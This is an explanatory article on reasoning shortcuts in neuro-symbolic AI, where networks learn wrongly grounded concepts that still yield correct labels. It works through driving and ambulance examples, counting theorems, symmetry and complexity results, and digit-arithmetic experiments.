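# How wrongly grounded concepts fail when rules or inputs change

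## What a reasoning shortcut is

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. Usually, a network turns raw input, such as an image, into a few named properties, and a logical procedure uses those properties to decide what to do. This appeals to engineers whose systems must comply with a regulation or safety constraint, because they can write the rule down instead of relying on a network to learn it from data.

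A network can attach the wrong meaning to the named properties and still lead to the right decision on everything in the training data. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It does no visible harm until the data or the rules change, but it can then do a great deal.

### A predictor in two parts

The models in question are neuro-symbolic predictors. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the subject, explains them with a simplified driving task. The input is one dashcam image, and the output, called the label, is "stop" or "go". The model connects the two through three concepts, which are named, discrete properties of the input: the presence of a red light, of a green light and of a pedestrian. One rule connects the concepts to the label: the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The designer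 supplies this rule in advance and assumes it is correct. Such rules are known as prior knowledge.

A neural network, the concept extractor, takes the image and outputs a probability for each concept. The inference layer then applies the rule to those probabilities to derive the label. The two parts are separate because the rule is about pedestrians and lights, while the input is pixels. The model has to learn to extract the concepts because nobody can write out by hand which arrangements of pixels amount to a pedestrian.

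The model usually has to learn concepts from training data that gives the correct label for each image but leaves the concepts unlabelled. The main reason is that concept labels are expensive, since someone must mark every property in every image, and the full version of the driving dataset has 21 per scene. Another reason is that developers of neuro-symbolic models have long advertised learning concepts from image labels alone as a strength, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. In statistical terms, the concepts are latent variables, quantities whose values the model must infer because the training data doesn't include them.

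Training reaches the extractor through the probability of the label. Call one complete assignment of values to the concepts a concept vector; three yes/no concepts give eight of them. If the rules attach exactly one label to each concept vector, as they do here, then for an image x and a label y

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every concept vector c that the rules allow together with y.

Suppose the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a green light, and treats the three as independent. The rule doesn't use the green light, so three cases lead to "stop": a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), both a red light and a pedestrian (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), and a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The probability of "stop" is their sum, 0.92. Training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of this sum for the correct label, averaged over all examples.

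If the extractor's first two outputs were swapped, giving 0.2 for a red light and 0.9 for a pedestrian, the probability of "stop" would still be 0.92. If the image shows a red light and an empty crossing, the swapped outputs are wrong, but the training objective gives them the same score as the original ones.

### Four families of model

Four approaches recur in the research on this problem, and they differ mainly in where the rules enter.

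*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) applies the sum above directly. It extends a probabilistic logic programming language so that a neural network can supply the probabilities of some of a program's facts. The network and program are trained together from the final answers.

In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) turned the rules into a penalty called Semantic Loss. It is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the constraint. They added this penalty, with a chosen weight, to an ordinary training loss.

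Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) describes learning as a search for the parameters that make the given formulas as true as possible.

Concept bottleneck models have the same two parts but normally learn the second part as well. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the prediction is f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concepts that people specify and f maps those concepts to the answer. The training data include labels for the concepts.

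The last family is therefore better described as related to neuro-symbolic predictors than as a type of them. Its reliance on concept labels should protect it from reasoning shortcuts, but newer versions rely on those labels less. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports that models trained on matched text and images now allow concept bottlenecks without explicit concept annotations. Marra and colleagues caution that such versions may inherit mismatches of meaning from the pretrained models that supply their concepts.

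The other three families differ in whether they guarantee validity, meaning that the predicted label follows the rules given the predicted concepts. DeepProbLog assigns zero probability to any label that conflicts with the rules, so it never outputs one. A network trained with Semantic Loss doesn't use the rules after training and can violate them on new inputs. Logic Tensor Networks still use the rules after training but can produce an inconsistent label in some cases. Validity is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted concepts are correct. For example, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and stops has followed its rule despite predicting the wrong concept.

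### Grounding, and how it goes wrong

Grounding is the link between a concept inside the model and the thing in the world that its name refers to. The extractor's "pedestrian" output is correctly grounded if it is high when pedestrians are in view and low when none are. The name doesn't affect training, which involves three variables and a formula and would run identically if the designer had called the variables A, B and C. Marconato and colleagues suspect that people overlook this because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means what the programmer intends, so they expect the same here.

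The overview connects the problem to a distinction from cognitive science. Stevan Harnad, who posed the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, separated discrimination from identification. A system discriminates if it gives different symbols to different kinds of thing, such as horses and cats. It identifies horses only if it gives them the symbol that people use for horses. A predictor trained on labels alone has to discriminate well enough to get the labels right, but its training objective doesn't require it to identify anything in this sense.

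A reasoning shortcut is a wrong grounding that still yields every correct label on the training distribution. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally with two conditions. The extractor's distribution over concepts must reach the highest likelihood that any setting of the network can reach on the training set, and it must differ from the true distribution over concepts. The first condition excludes the ordinary mistakes of a half-trained network, which longer training or more examples would correct. The training objective gives no reason to correct the remaining errors, since the model is already at an optimum.

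In the driving task, the extractor that mistakes pedestrians for red lights meets both conditions, and so does one that swaps the two concepts completely. According to the overview, reasoning shortcuts occur because the rules allow the right label to follow from the wrong concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn those concepts.

Weaker supervision leaves more room for error. In an extreme case from Marra and colleagues, a model is given three images of handwritten digits, and the only requirement is that its readings of the first two add up to its reading of the third. The model can satisfy this by reading every image as a zero, because 0 + 0 = 0.

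Shortcuts are not inevitable. A predictor can learn the intended concepts by luck, or because something in its architecture favours them. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but they report that models trained in the standard way have learned them on multiple benchmarks.

### How it differs from an ordinary shortcut

Reasoning shortcuts can be confused with shortcut learning, an older problem in machine learning with a similar name. An ordinary shortcut is a spurious cue in the input that correlates with the label in the training data, such as a watermark on a photograph, the background behind an object or text printed on an X-ray scan. A classifier that relies on the watermark scores well until it has to classify pictures without one. The problem usually comes from how the data was collected, so the natural remedy is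 to collect data in which the cue doesn't predict the label.

That remedy can fail completely against a reasoning shortcut. Even if a driving dataset has no labelling errors and contains every combination of red light, green light and pedestrian, an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights still gets every label right, because the rule treats the two alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, whereas ordinary shortcuts come from correlations in the images.

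Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a task small enough for the training set to cover every possible input. The input was three bits, and the label was their parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Each label is compatible with four of the eight possible concept vectors, so even complete data isn't enough to identify the right one. They trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks from different random starts until they had 30 near-optimal models of each kind. All of them had learned a reasoning shortcut. When the team forced the models to process each bit separately, none did. Changing the network's design can therefore prevent shortcuts that more data cannot, at least when the input comes in separate pieces. A dashcam image doesn't come in separate pieces, so a system must first find the objects in it before it can process them one at a time.

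The contrast should not be drawn too sharply. Gaps in the data also cause reasoning shortcuts, or multiply them, and a neuro-symbolic predictor can suffer from watermarks like any other network. The two problems also share an awkward property, which is that accuracy on familiar data reveals neither. (Some research on question answering uses "reasoning shortcut" for a language model that matches keywords where it should combine several facts. That is a different phenomenon.)

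### The promise at stake, and two ways to test it

Marconato and colleagues say that reasoning shortcuts would not matter if people only wanted a predictor to give accurate, rule-abiding labels on familiar data. But those who build neuro-symbolic predictors also expect to reuse the learned concepts in other tasks, and they expect people to be able to read the concepts as the reasons for a decision. A shortcut makes those reasons misleading.

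Researchers have expected to reuse these models' networks since the first models were built. In 2018, Manhaeve and colleagues trained a digit classifier on pairs of images labeled only with the sum of their digits, and wrote that the resulting network "can then be reused for arbitrary tasks involving digits". This is true only if the network has learned the digits. It could instead have learned something else that happens to produce the right sums, and the training scores would not show this.

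Two kinds of change can make wrongly grounded concepts fail. An input shift changes which inputs or concept combinations occur but leaves the rules the same. A rule change means using the same concept extractor with different rules.

Extending a toy case from the overview shows both an input shift and a rule change. Suppose the training set for digit addition consists of two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The combinations that occur in training, here (4, 5) and (3, 2), are called the support. In an input shift, the rule is still addition, but the model is given a pair outside the support, such as (4, 2). It computes 3 + 4 and outputs 7 instead of 6. In a rule change, the model might be given the familiar images (4, 5) but asked for their product. It computes 3 × 6 and outputs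 18 instead of 20.

Some shortcuts fail only one of the tests. A model that always swaps pedestrians and red lights still gives the right label for every combination of the three concepts, so new combinations will never expose the swap under the original rule. Exposing it requires a rule that treats the two differently, such as one that lets an ambulance pass a red light in an emergency. A model can therefore pass a demanding test on new data with its concepts still wrong.

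To see a shortcut directly, researchers measure labels and concepts separately. *Concept Bottleneck Models* already reported task accuracy and concept accuracy as two numbers. Work on reasoning shortcuts mostly uses the F1 score, which combines precision (of the images in which the model finds a pedestrian, the share that contain one) and recall (of the images that contain a pedestrian, the share in which the model finds one):

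F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 when reported as a percentage. Label F1 is computed on the final decisions and concept F1 on the concepts. Both are usually averaged over the separate classes or properties, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Concept F1 requires a test set with concept labels, even if training used none, and many applications have no such set.

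A reasoning shortcut shows up as a high label F1 with a low concept F1. In their digit experiments, Marconato and colleagues treated a concept F1 below about 95 percent as the typical sign. But an average concept F1 can hide which concepts the model gets wrong. Suppose the extractor mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians, recognises green lights perfectly, and is tested on images that never contain both a pedestrian and a red light. Its label F1 is 1. Its concept F1 is 0 for pedestrians, 0 for red lights and 1 for green lights, which averages to 0.33. A model that is mediocre at recognising all three could have the same average. Careful studies therefore also include confusion matrices, which tabulate true concept values against predicted ones and show which concept the model has mistaken for which.

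## Why right and wrong concepts agree in training and part later

A model with a reasoning shortcut makes the same mistake across a whole class of scenes, such as labeling lone pedestrians as red lights whatever they look like. A table can therefore describe the model's behavior without reference to pixels, by listing the combination of concepts the model outputs for each true combination. Marconato and colleagues based their 2023 analysis on such tables, as does much of the later theory.

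### The equation a shortcut satisfies

Write g for the true concept vector of a scene and a(g) for the concept vector that the model assigns to it. The function a is the concept remapping. In a correctly grounded model it is the identity, a(g) = g. Write b for the rules, as a function that takes a concept vector and returns a label. The true label is then b(g), and the model's label is b(a(g)), because the inference layer applies the same rules to whatever the extractor passes on. The model gets every training label right if

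b(a(g)) = b(g) for every g in the support.

The identity satisfies this equation, and a reasoning shortcut is any other remapping that does. The equation only requires a(g) to be a concept vector with the same label as g, so a(g) can differ from g. The rules sort the concept vectors into groups, one per label. Training on labels keeps a(g) in the same group as g but doesn't determine which vector in that group it is.

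An extractor may treat images with the same concepts differently. For example, it might recognise pedestrians by day but report them as red lights at night. Marconato and colleagues allow for this in their overview by defining a(g) as the average of the extractor's output over all images whose true concepts are g, so a(g) is a probability distribution over concept vectors. They call the remapping deterministic if it sends each g to a single vector with certainty. Deterministic remappings are easier to list, and they generate most of the others.

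The equation covers only the support. Suppose the training images show red lights and pedestrians, but never both at once. A model could recognise each hazard when it appears alone but detect neither when they appear together. It would have the right concepts on every training image and still drive through a red light at a pedestrian. The overview also counts this as a reasoning shortcut, since the remapping differs from the identity somewhere, but attributes it to a failure to generalise to a new combination rather than a misunderstanding of the training data. Correct grounding on familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee correct grounding when the inputs change. A real network may well recognise both hazards together, but only because of its architecture or luck, since no training label depends on it.

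### When new rules are safe

Now keep the extractor and replace the rules b with new rules b′. The reused model outputs b′(a(g)) where the right answer is b′(g), so reuse is safe only if

b′(a(g)) = b′(g) for every g in the new support.

The identity always satisfies b′(a(g)) = b′(g). Whether a shortcut does depends on the new rules, but it can't fail on the old support if the new label depends only on the old one, so that b′(g) = h(b(g)) for some function h. For example, a new rule might turn on a warning light whenever the car must stop. Every shortcut then gives the right answer on the old support, however badly it mixes up the concepts, because b′(a(g)) = h(b(a(g))) = h(b(g)) = b′(g).

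The converse also holds if the network is flexible enough to learn any remapping. Suppose the new rules give different labels to two concept vectors that had the same label under the old rules, and at least one of them, call it g₁, occurs in both the old and new data. The remapping that sends g₁ to the other vector and leaves everything else unchanged is a shortcut under the old rules, but it gives the wrong label under the new ones. So on familiar scenes, new rules are safe for every possible shortcut exactly when they give the same label to any two vectors that had the same label under the old rules. This severely limits reuse, because people usually reuse concepts to find out something they couldn't already tell from the old labels.

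Nothing constrains the concept mapping a on scenes that the training data did not cover. A rule gives the right label under every possible remapping only if it always returns the same label.

### The ambulance, worked through

Marconato and colleagues illustrated the danger in 2023 with an autonomous ambulance. A model learns its concepts under the ordinary rule, "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and engineers then reuse them in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. To make the example exact, suppose the emergency rule is "go if and only if there is no pedestrian", a dashboard switch signals when there is an emergency, and the extractor always reads green lights correctly. The four kinds of scene are then a clear road, a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together. The counts below come from listing every remapping by hand, not from a published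 source.

Under the ordinary rule, only the clear road means "go", so the model must classify a clear road correctly to avoid mistakes in training. The other three scenes all mean "stop", so the model can classify each of them as any of the three without making a mistake. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible remappings, of which one is the identity and the other 26 are shortcuts.

Under the emergency rule the decision depends only on whether the model reports a pedestrian, so each scene can be checked separately.

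- A red light alone should now mean "go". One of the three readings (red light alone) gives that, and the other two include a pedestrian who isn't there, so the ambulance stops for no reason.
- A pedestrian alone should mean "stop". The model drives on if it reports only a red light, and stops under the other two readings.
- The same is true when a pedestrian and a red light appear together.

The ambulance avoids driving at pedestrians if it reads both pedestrian scenes in one of the two safe ways, which happens in 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the 27 remappings. The other 15, all shortcuts, make it drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Eight of the 12 make it stop needlessly at a lone red light. The remaining four cause no driving mistakes. They are the identity and three shortcuts that misread only the colour of the light when a pedestrian is present. Those three are still misgrounded,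 and a rule for counting red lights would expose them.

The 26 shortcuts therefore divide into 15 that are dangerous, 8 that are merely obstructive and 3 that do no harm here.

How often the ambulance makes a mistake depends on how common each kind of scene is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of emergency scenes contain a pedestrian and 40 percent a red light, independently of each other. Then 36 percent of scenes have a red light alone, 6 percent a pedestrian alone, and 4 percent both. The table compares three shortcuts. Its last two columns give shares of all emergency scenes.

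| Shortcut | Red light alone (36%) | Pedestrian alone (6%) | Both (4%) | Wrong decisions | Unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every hazard as a red light | Goes, correctly | Goes, unsafe | Goes, unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Reads every hazard as a pedestrian | Stops needlessly | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly | 36% | 0% |
| Swaps red lights and pedestrians | Stops needlessly | Goes, unsafe | Stops, correctly | 42% | 6% |

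The model with the fewest wrong decisions is the most dangerous of the three. It never stops for pedestrians, and its error rate is low only because pedestrians are rare. The model that reads every hazard as a pedestrian makes more than three times as many errors but endangers nobody. An engineer who chose between these models by their accuracy under the new rule would therefore choose the most dangerous one. Experiments in simulated driving have measured drops in accuracy under an emergency rule of this kind, but those figures combine needless stops with collisions unless the experimenters report them separately.

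Training under both rules at once would reduce the 27 remappings to the four that satisfy both. Researchers have tried this remedy on digit arithmetic.

### Counting the shortcuts

The hand count is a small case of a theorem from the 2023 paper. In the version that Marconato and colleagues give in their overview, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

A network may learn the wrong concepts and still predict the right label for every combination of concepts that occurs in training. The number of deterministic ways this can happen is Σ 1[ b(a(g)) = b(g) for every g in the support ] − 1, summed over every deterministic remapping a that the network can learn. Here g is a combination of true concepts, a maps it to the concepts the network learns, b is the rule that turns concepts into a label, and the support is the set of combinations that occur in training. One is subtracted because the sum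 also counts the correct mapping, which leaves every concept unchanged.

The bracket contributes 1 if a remapping gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the identity, so any result above zero means that the task admits shortcuts. (The 2023 version leaves the identity in, and there the threshold is one.)

The theorem makes three assumptions about how the data is generated. The label must depend on the image only through the concepts. Each image must determine its concepts, which fails if fog hides a pedestrian completely. The rules must assign exactly one label to each concept vector. Digit addition fits these assumptions well, and the simplified driving task also fits them as long as the relevant objects are visible in the image.

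The count in the formula depends on the rules, the support, the set of remappings the network can learn, and the training objective, which determines the condition inside the bracket. The rules matter most in practice because the count grows quickly with the number of concept vectors that share a label. If M vectors share a label and all of them occur in training, the network can map each one to any of the M, which multiplies the number of remappings by Mᴹ. In the ambulance example, M is 3 for "stop" and 1 for "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 remappings. If the extractor can also misread green lights, six vectors have the label "stop" and two have the label "go", and the number rises to 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624.

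Gaps in the training data allow more remappings. If training never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the model may label that scene in any of four ways, including as a clear road, which raises the number of remappings from 27 to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. In nine of these, the car drives on when a pedestrian and a red light appear together, even under the ordinary rule.

Restricting the network reduces the number of shortcuts. The overview uses the example of two bits and their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ. Each label comes from two possible concept vectors, so 2² × 2² = 16 remappings fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network must read each bit separately with the same function, the only shortcut left is flipping both bits. With three bits and their parity, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings fit the data if the network is unrestricted. The same restriction leaves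 no shortcuts here, because flipping all three bits changes the parity. This fits the 2023 parity experiment, where reading the bits one by one removed every shortcut.

A large count shows that many wrong solutions exist, but not how likely training is to find one, because a network doesn't pick a remapping at random. Most of the 186,624 remappings are bizarre, such as one that reports a green light only if a pedestrian is crossing against a red one, and a network may have no tendency to learn them. A count of zero is much more informative, because it means there is no wrong solution for training to find.

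The same deterministic shortcuts affect every family of neuro-symbolic predictor, because all of them apply the rules the same way once the extractor is certain about the concepts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) already pointed out that softening the rules into fuzzy logic usually preserves the unwanted solutions along with the intended one. Switching from DeepProbLog to Logic Tensor Networks therefore does not remove the shortcuts by itself.

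Some remappings aren't deterministic. For models that reason with probabilities, Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that any mixture of deterministic solutions is also a solution. If the extractor puts half its probability on "red light alone" and half on "pedestrian alone", the probability of "stop" is still 1. Two deterministic solutions are therefore enough to produce infinitely many mixed ones, but not every model can express them. An extractor that treats its outputs as independent and gives 0.5 to each hazard also gives 0.25 to a clear road, so its probability of "stop" is only 0.75. Training pushes such a model away from justified uncertainty and towards a confident reading that may be wrong.

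Suppose the theorem's assumptions hold, and spreading probability across concept vectors with different labels never increases the inference layer's confidence in a label. Then a task with no deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts of any kind. DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and some versions of Logic Tensor Networks meet the condition on the inference layer. If a developer using one of them eliminates all deterministic shortcuts, a model that reaches the best possible score on the labels has learned the right concepts. This guarantee does not hold if the rules allow more than one label for a concept vector, because mixed solutions unrelated to the deterministic ones can then exist and may be the only optimal ones.

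### Why a low label error promises little about the concepts

The counting argument assumes unlimited data and a perfectly trained model. Statisticians usually ask the more practical question of how large the concept error can be when the measured label error is low. Yang and colleagues answered it in 2024 with a negative result, which Marconato and colleagues restate in their overview.

The result uses knowledge complexity, which is the number of concept vectors that the rules exclude for a label, averaged over the labels as they occur in the data. With the four scenes and illustrative rates from the ambulance example, "go" excludes three vectors and occurs 54 percent of the time, while "stop" excludes one and occurs 46 percent of the time, so the knowledge complexity is 0.54 × 3 + 0.46 × 1 = 2.08. The maximum is one less than the number of concept vectors, so it is 3 here. A task reaches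 the maximum only if each label that occurs leaves a single concept vector possible.

Yang and colleagues proved that whenever the knowledge complexity is below this maximum, some extractor has zero label error and an unbounded concept error. They measured both errors by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the truth. In the driving task, for example, suppose the extractor that reads every hazard as a red light sees a lone pedestrian and gives probability ε to the truth and 1 − ε to "red light alone". Both readings mean "stop", so the label error is zero for any ε. The concept error on that scene is −log ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

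An unbounded concept error is less serious than it sounds, because the logarithmic penalty for confident mistakes has no limit and one kind of scene is enough to make the average infinite. The same extractor gets the concept vector wrong in 10 percent of scenes. The theorem also proves only that such an extractor exists, which rules out a general guarantee that keeping label error below one threshold keeps concept error below another. Developers can't easily avoid this problem by raising the knowledge complexity to its maximum, because the labels would then have to be as detailed as the concepts, which would effectively make them concept labels.

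Inputs that come in separate pieces can be an exception. Wang and colleagues (2023), whose result the overview also presents, considered models that apply one shared reader to each of k independent inputs, such as the two images in a digit sum. They required the rules to give different labels to any two vectors that each repeat a single value, such as (3, 3) and (4, 4). Addition meets this requirement because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but exclusive-or doesn't because 0 and 0 give the same result as 1 and 1. If the rules meet the requirement, then as the label error falls, the concept error is at most of the order of the k-th root of the label error.

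The square root comes from pairs of equal digits. Suppose the digit reader misreads a fraction q of all fours as threes. In a pair of fours, it misreads both with probability q² and gives the sum as 6 instead of 8. These errors show up in the labels, so q can be no larger than roughly the square root of the label error. A label error of 1 in 10,000 would then limit the concept error to the order of 1 in 100, up to a constant. This argument requires pairs of equal digits in the data. The toy training set contains only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, so a shared reader could still go wrong there.

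A dashcam image doesn't come in separate pieces, so it lacks this advantage. Even where a bound of this type applies, it covers only the distribution that produced the training data. According to the overview, a low concept error on that distribution may not prevent failures on combinations the model hasn't seen.

### Symmetric rules, and the cost of checking them

Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the ordinary driving rule unchanged. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Akihiro Takemura, Katsumi Inoue and Masaaki Nishino asked whether looking for such swaps is enough to find shortcuts in general.

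They recast the task as a puzzle in which a network has already sorted images of the digits 0 to 3 into four correct piles and only has to name them. Training requires the names of the piles for 0 and 3 to add up to 3, and likewise for 1 and 2. Eight ways of assigning the four names satisfy both constraints. One is correct and the other seven are shortcuts, including one that just swaps 1 and 2.

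If each pile must get a different name, a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two names never turns one valid naming into another. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino proved that this condition is necessary and found that it is not sufficient. For example, a task might have three piles, for 0, 1 and 2, and require each name to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping two names always breaks this rule, but rotating all three does not, so (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid. A developer who checks every pair of concepts for confusion and finds none may still have a shortcut that moves three concepts at once.

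Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. An alternative naming is easy to verify once found, but every known method of proving that none exists can take exponential time in the size of the problem. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints from a given list that would remove all shortcuts is NP-hard.

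These statements describe the worst case, and small tasks are manageable. Takemura and colleagues ran a logic solver on eight benchmarks, and it took about half a second or less on each. In a digit-addition task with five digits, the solver found two shortcuts, but none when each digit had to have its own name. In both driving benchmarks, which have 21 concepts each, it reached its cap of 10,000 shortcuts whether or not each concept had to have its own name. The team used only a few synthetic examples for the driving tasks, so a full training set might rule out some of these shortcuts.

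Requiring each concept to have its own name simplifies the mathematics but excludes shortcuts that merge concepts. In the ambulance example, only 6 of the 27 remappings keep all the scenes distinct. A check restricted to those six would miss the model that classifies every hazard as a red light.

Concept labels can identify the right naming when the rules allow several, and sometimes very few labels are needed. In the four-pile puzzle, asking for the true name of the first pile reduces eight possibilities to two, and one more question identifies the right one. In general, with r names and k shortcuts, at least log(k + 1)/log r questions, rounded up, are needed, and asking about every pile on which the valid namings disagree is always enough. These figures assume that the piles are already pure, and a network that has mixed up its images needs more than a few names.

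Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a problem in applying this framework to driving. (This is a different Xu from the one behind Semantic Loss.) The earlier work's definition of symmetry applies one relabelling to all outputs, which must share a single set of names, with as many names as outputs. The driving benchmarks have 20 independent yes/no concepts (a twenty-first follows from four others), each with only two values, so they must be translated before the definition applies. Xu showed on a different benchmark that the result depends on the translation. Under one obvious translation, symmetry failed to account for 91 percent of the pairs of solutions. Under a definition that let each concept have its own relabelling, the figure was 0 percent for the same rule. Xu doesn't claim that the earlier counts are wrong under their own encoding.

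With the corrected definition, Xu worked through the full driving rules, which map the 20 concepts to four actions. Of the 1,048,576 possible concept vectors, 812,250 lead to a plain "stop" with no turn allowed. Relabelling values explains almost none of this ambiguity. The only symmetry is that flipping the concept "follow" never changes the decision, because the rest of the logic makes it redundant. This symmetry is enough to ensure that no reachable decision uniquely determines the concepts. But it doesn't explain why the model confuses pedestrians with red lights, since "pedestrian only" and "red light only" differ in two concepts, neither of which is "follow". For every reachable decision, more than 99.6 percent of the pairs of concept vectors that lead to it are unrelated by symmetry. Excluding impossible scenes, such as a light that is red and green at once, shrinks the sets of vectors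 by factors of 2.6 to 6.7 but still leaves at least 97 percent of pairs unexplained.

This does not contradict the claim that shortcuts come from symmetric rules, because the two claims use "symmetric" differently. Xu's symmetries change the values within each concept, such as from yes to no. The simplified driving rule is symmetric under a different operation, exchanging one concept with another. Neither kind of symmetry covers merging several concepts into one. The equation b(a(g)) = b(g) covers all three cases, so it is the safer definition, and symmetry is best treated as one common way of satisfying it.

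### Which shortcuts training selects

Xu ran an experiment to see which of the outcomes that training permits in theory occur in practice. Xu trained twenty small networks on pairs of handwritten digits, ten with only the sum as the label and ten with only the product. The training pairs were random, with no combination held back. Xu then tested each network on the same 2,000 pairs, looking for cases in which it got the digits wrong but the answer right.

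The sum models produced no such case. The product models produced 94, all with a true product of zero. There were none for the other 48 answers that more than one pair of digits can give, such as a product of 12 (3 × 4 or 2 × 6), although the rules make errors possible for all of them.

Zero is special because it absorbs the other digit. Write p₁(0) and p₂(0) for the probabilities that the model gives to a zero in each image. The probability of a zero product is

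1 − (1 − p₁(0)) × (1 − p₂(0)).

When the model assigns a probability near 1 to one image being a zero, the probability it gives the correct product is also close to 1, whatever it predicts for the other image. Training on that pair then does almost nothing to correct the second digit. To test this explanation, Xu changed the multiplication table so that 7 played the role of zero and retrained the models. All 33 errors of this type then occurred where the answer was 7.

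Part of the pattern comes from arithmetic rather than training. If one factor is zero, misreading the other doesn't change the product, whereas elsewhere two misreadings have to cancel out. Xu estimated the arithmetic part by drawing random errors at each model's error rates. Nearly all the random errors that preserved the answer also involved a zero, but there were only 6.2 per model, compared with 9.4 in the trained models. The multiplication rule therefore explains why these errors occur at zero, and only the roughly 50% excess in the trained models suggests an effect of training.

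These models also read about 97 percent of the pairs correctly. Their errors were isolated mistakes that the label did not reveal, and no model consistently misread any digit. Xu proved that no relabelling of the digits, even a separate one for each image, preserves the whole sum task or the whole product task, so the models had no opportunity to learn a consistent swap. The experiment is good evidence that most theoretical ambiguities never cause errors, at least in well-trained digit models, but it is weak evidence about a task such as driving, where consistent misreadings fit all the data.

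The same formula applies to driving, with hazards in place of zeros. If an extractor treats its outputs as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(pedestrian)). With outputs of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, a small increase in the red-light output raises this probability eight times as much as an equal increase in the pedestrian output. Training therefore raises the higher output more strongly, even if the scene shows only a pedestrian. This would favour models that merge the two hazards into one concept over models that swap them. Xu's trained models covered digits and synthetic objects, so applying this to driving is an extrapolation. If it is right, a model's behaviour in an emergency depends heavily on which concept gets ahead early in training. A model that labels both hazards "pedestrian" stops too often, while one that labels both "red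 light" doesn't stop at all.

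## Tests on digit arithmetic

Handwritten digits are useful for studying reasoning shortcuts because researchers know the true value of every image and can often list every wrong reading that fits the training labels. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of digits from 0 to 9. Most experiments give a model two images and the sum of their values, so the digits are the concepts and addition is the rule.

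### Even and odd digits

For their even-odd task, Marconato and colleagues kept only 16 of the 100 possible ordered pairs. Ignoring order, the training set contains eight sums:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12 and 2 + 8 = 10
- 1 + 5 = 6, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12 and 3 + 7 = 10

The team trained models from three families on 6,720 examples, with ten runs each. They chose the training settings by label score, as is usual, and then scored labels and concepts separately from 0 to 100.

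| Model family | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would identify about one digit in ten correctly. These models did far worse on the digits while getting most of the sums right, so their errors must be systematic.

A model can misread digits and still get the training sums right. Suppose it reads 0 as d. To get 0 + 6 right, it must read 6 as 6 − d. The other even training pairs then require it to read 4 as 4 + d, 8 as 8 − d and 2 as 2 + d. Every even training pair adds 0, 2 or 4 to 6 or 8, so the two errors cancel. In the same way, the model can raise 1 and 3 by some amount e and lower 5, 7 and 9 by e.

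Every reading must lie between 0 and 9, so d and e can each take six values, from 0 to 5. That gives 36 digit maps, of which 35 are shortcuts. (Marconato and colleagues count seven options for each group and 49 in total, but their equations have only six solutions for each group.) A nonzero d makes the model misread every even digit, and a nonzero e makes it misread every odd one. A shortcut in both groups should therefore produce concept scores close to zero.

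In the best runs of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, the model used only three digit values, as just two of the 36 maps do. One (d = 3, e = 2) sends 0, 1, 5 and 6 to 3; 2, 3, 7 and 8 to 5; and 4 and 9 to 7. The other (d = 2, e = 3) uses only 2, 4 and 6. DeepProbLog's average label score of 85 shows that its typical run had not fully learned even the sums, so those runs are not strictly shortcuts.

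### Why reading each digit separately does not help

All of these models already processed each image separately. In the parity experiment, that restriction removed every shortcut. It also does so for addition if the training set contains all 100 pairs. Marconato and colleagues found that between 83 and 100 percent of near-optimal models, depending on the family, learned a shortcut when the network processed both images at once, but none did when it processed them separately.

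Separate passes work there because pairs of equal digits determine each digit's value, but the even-odd training set never pairs a digit with itself. Separate passes still stop the model from reading the same digit differently in different pairs, but they can't rule out the shifts by d and e, which are already consistent across pairs.

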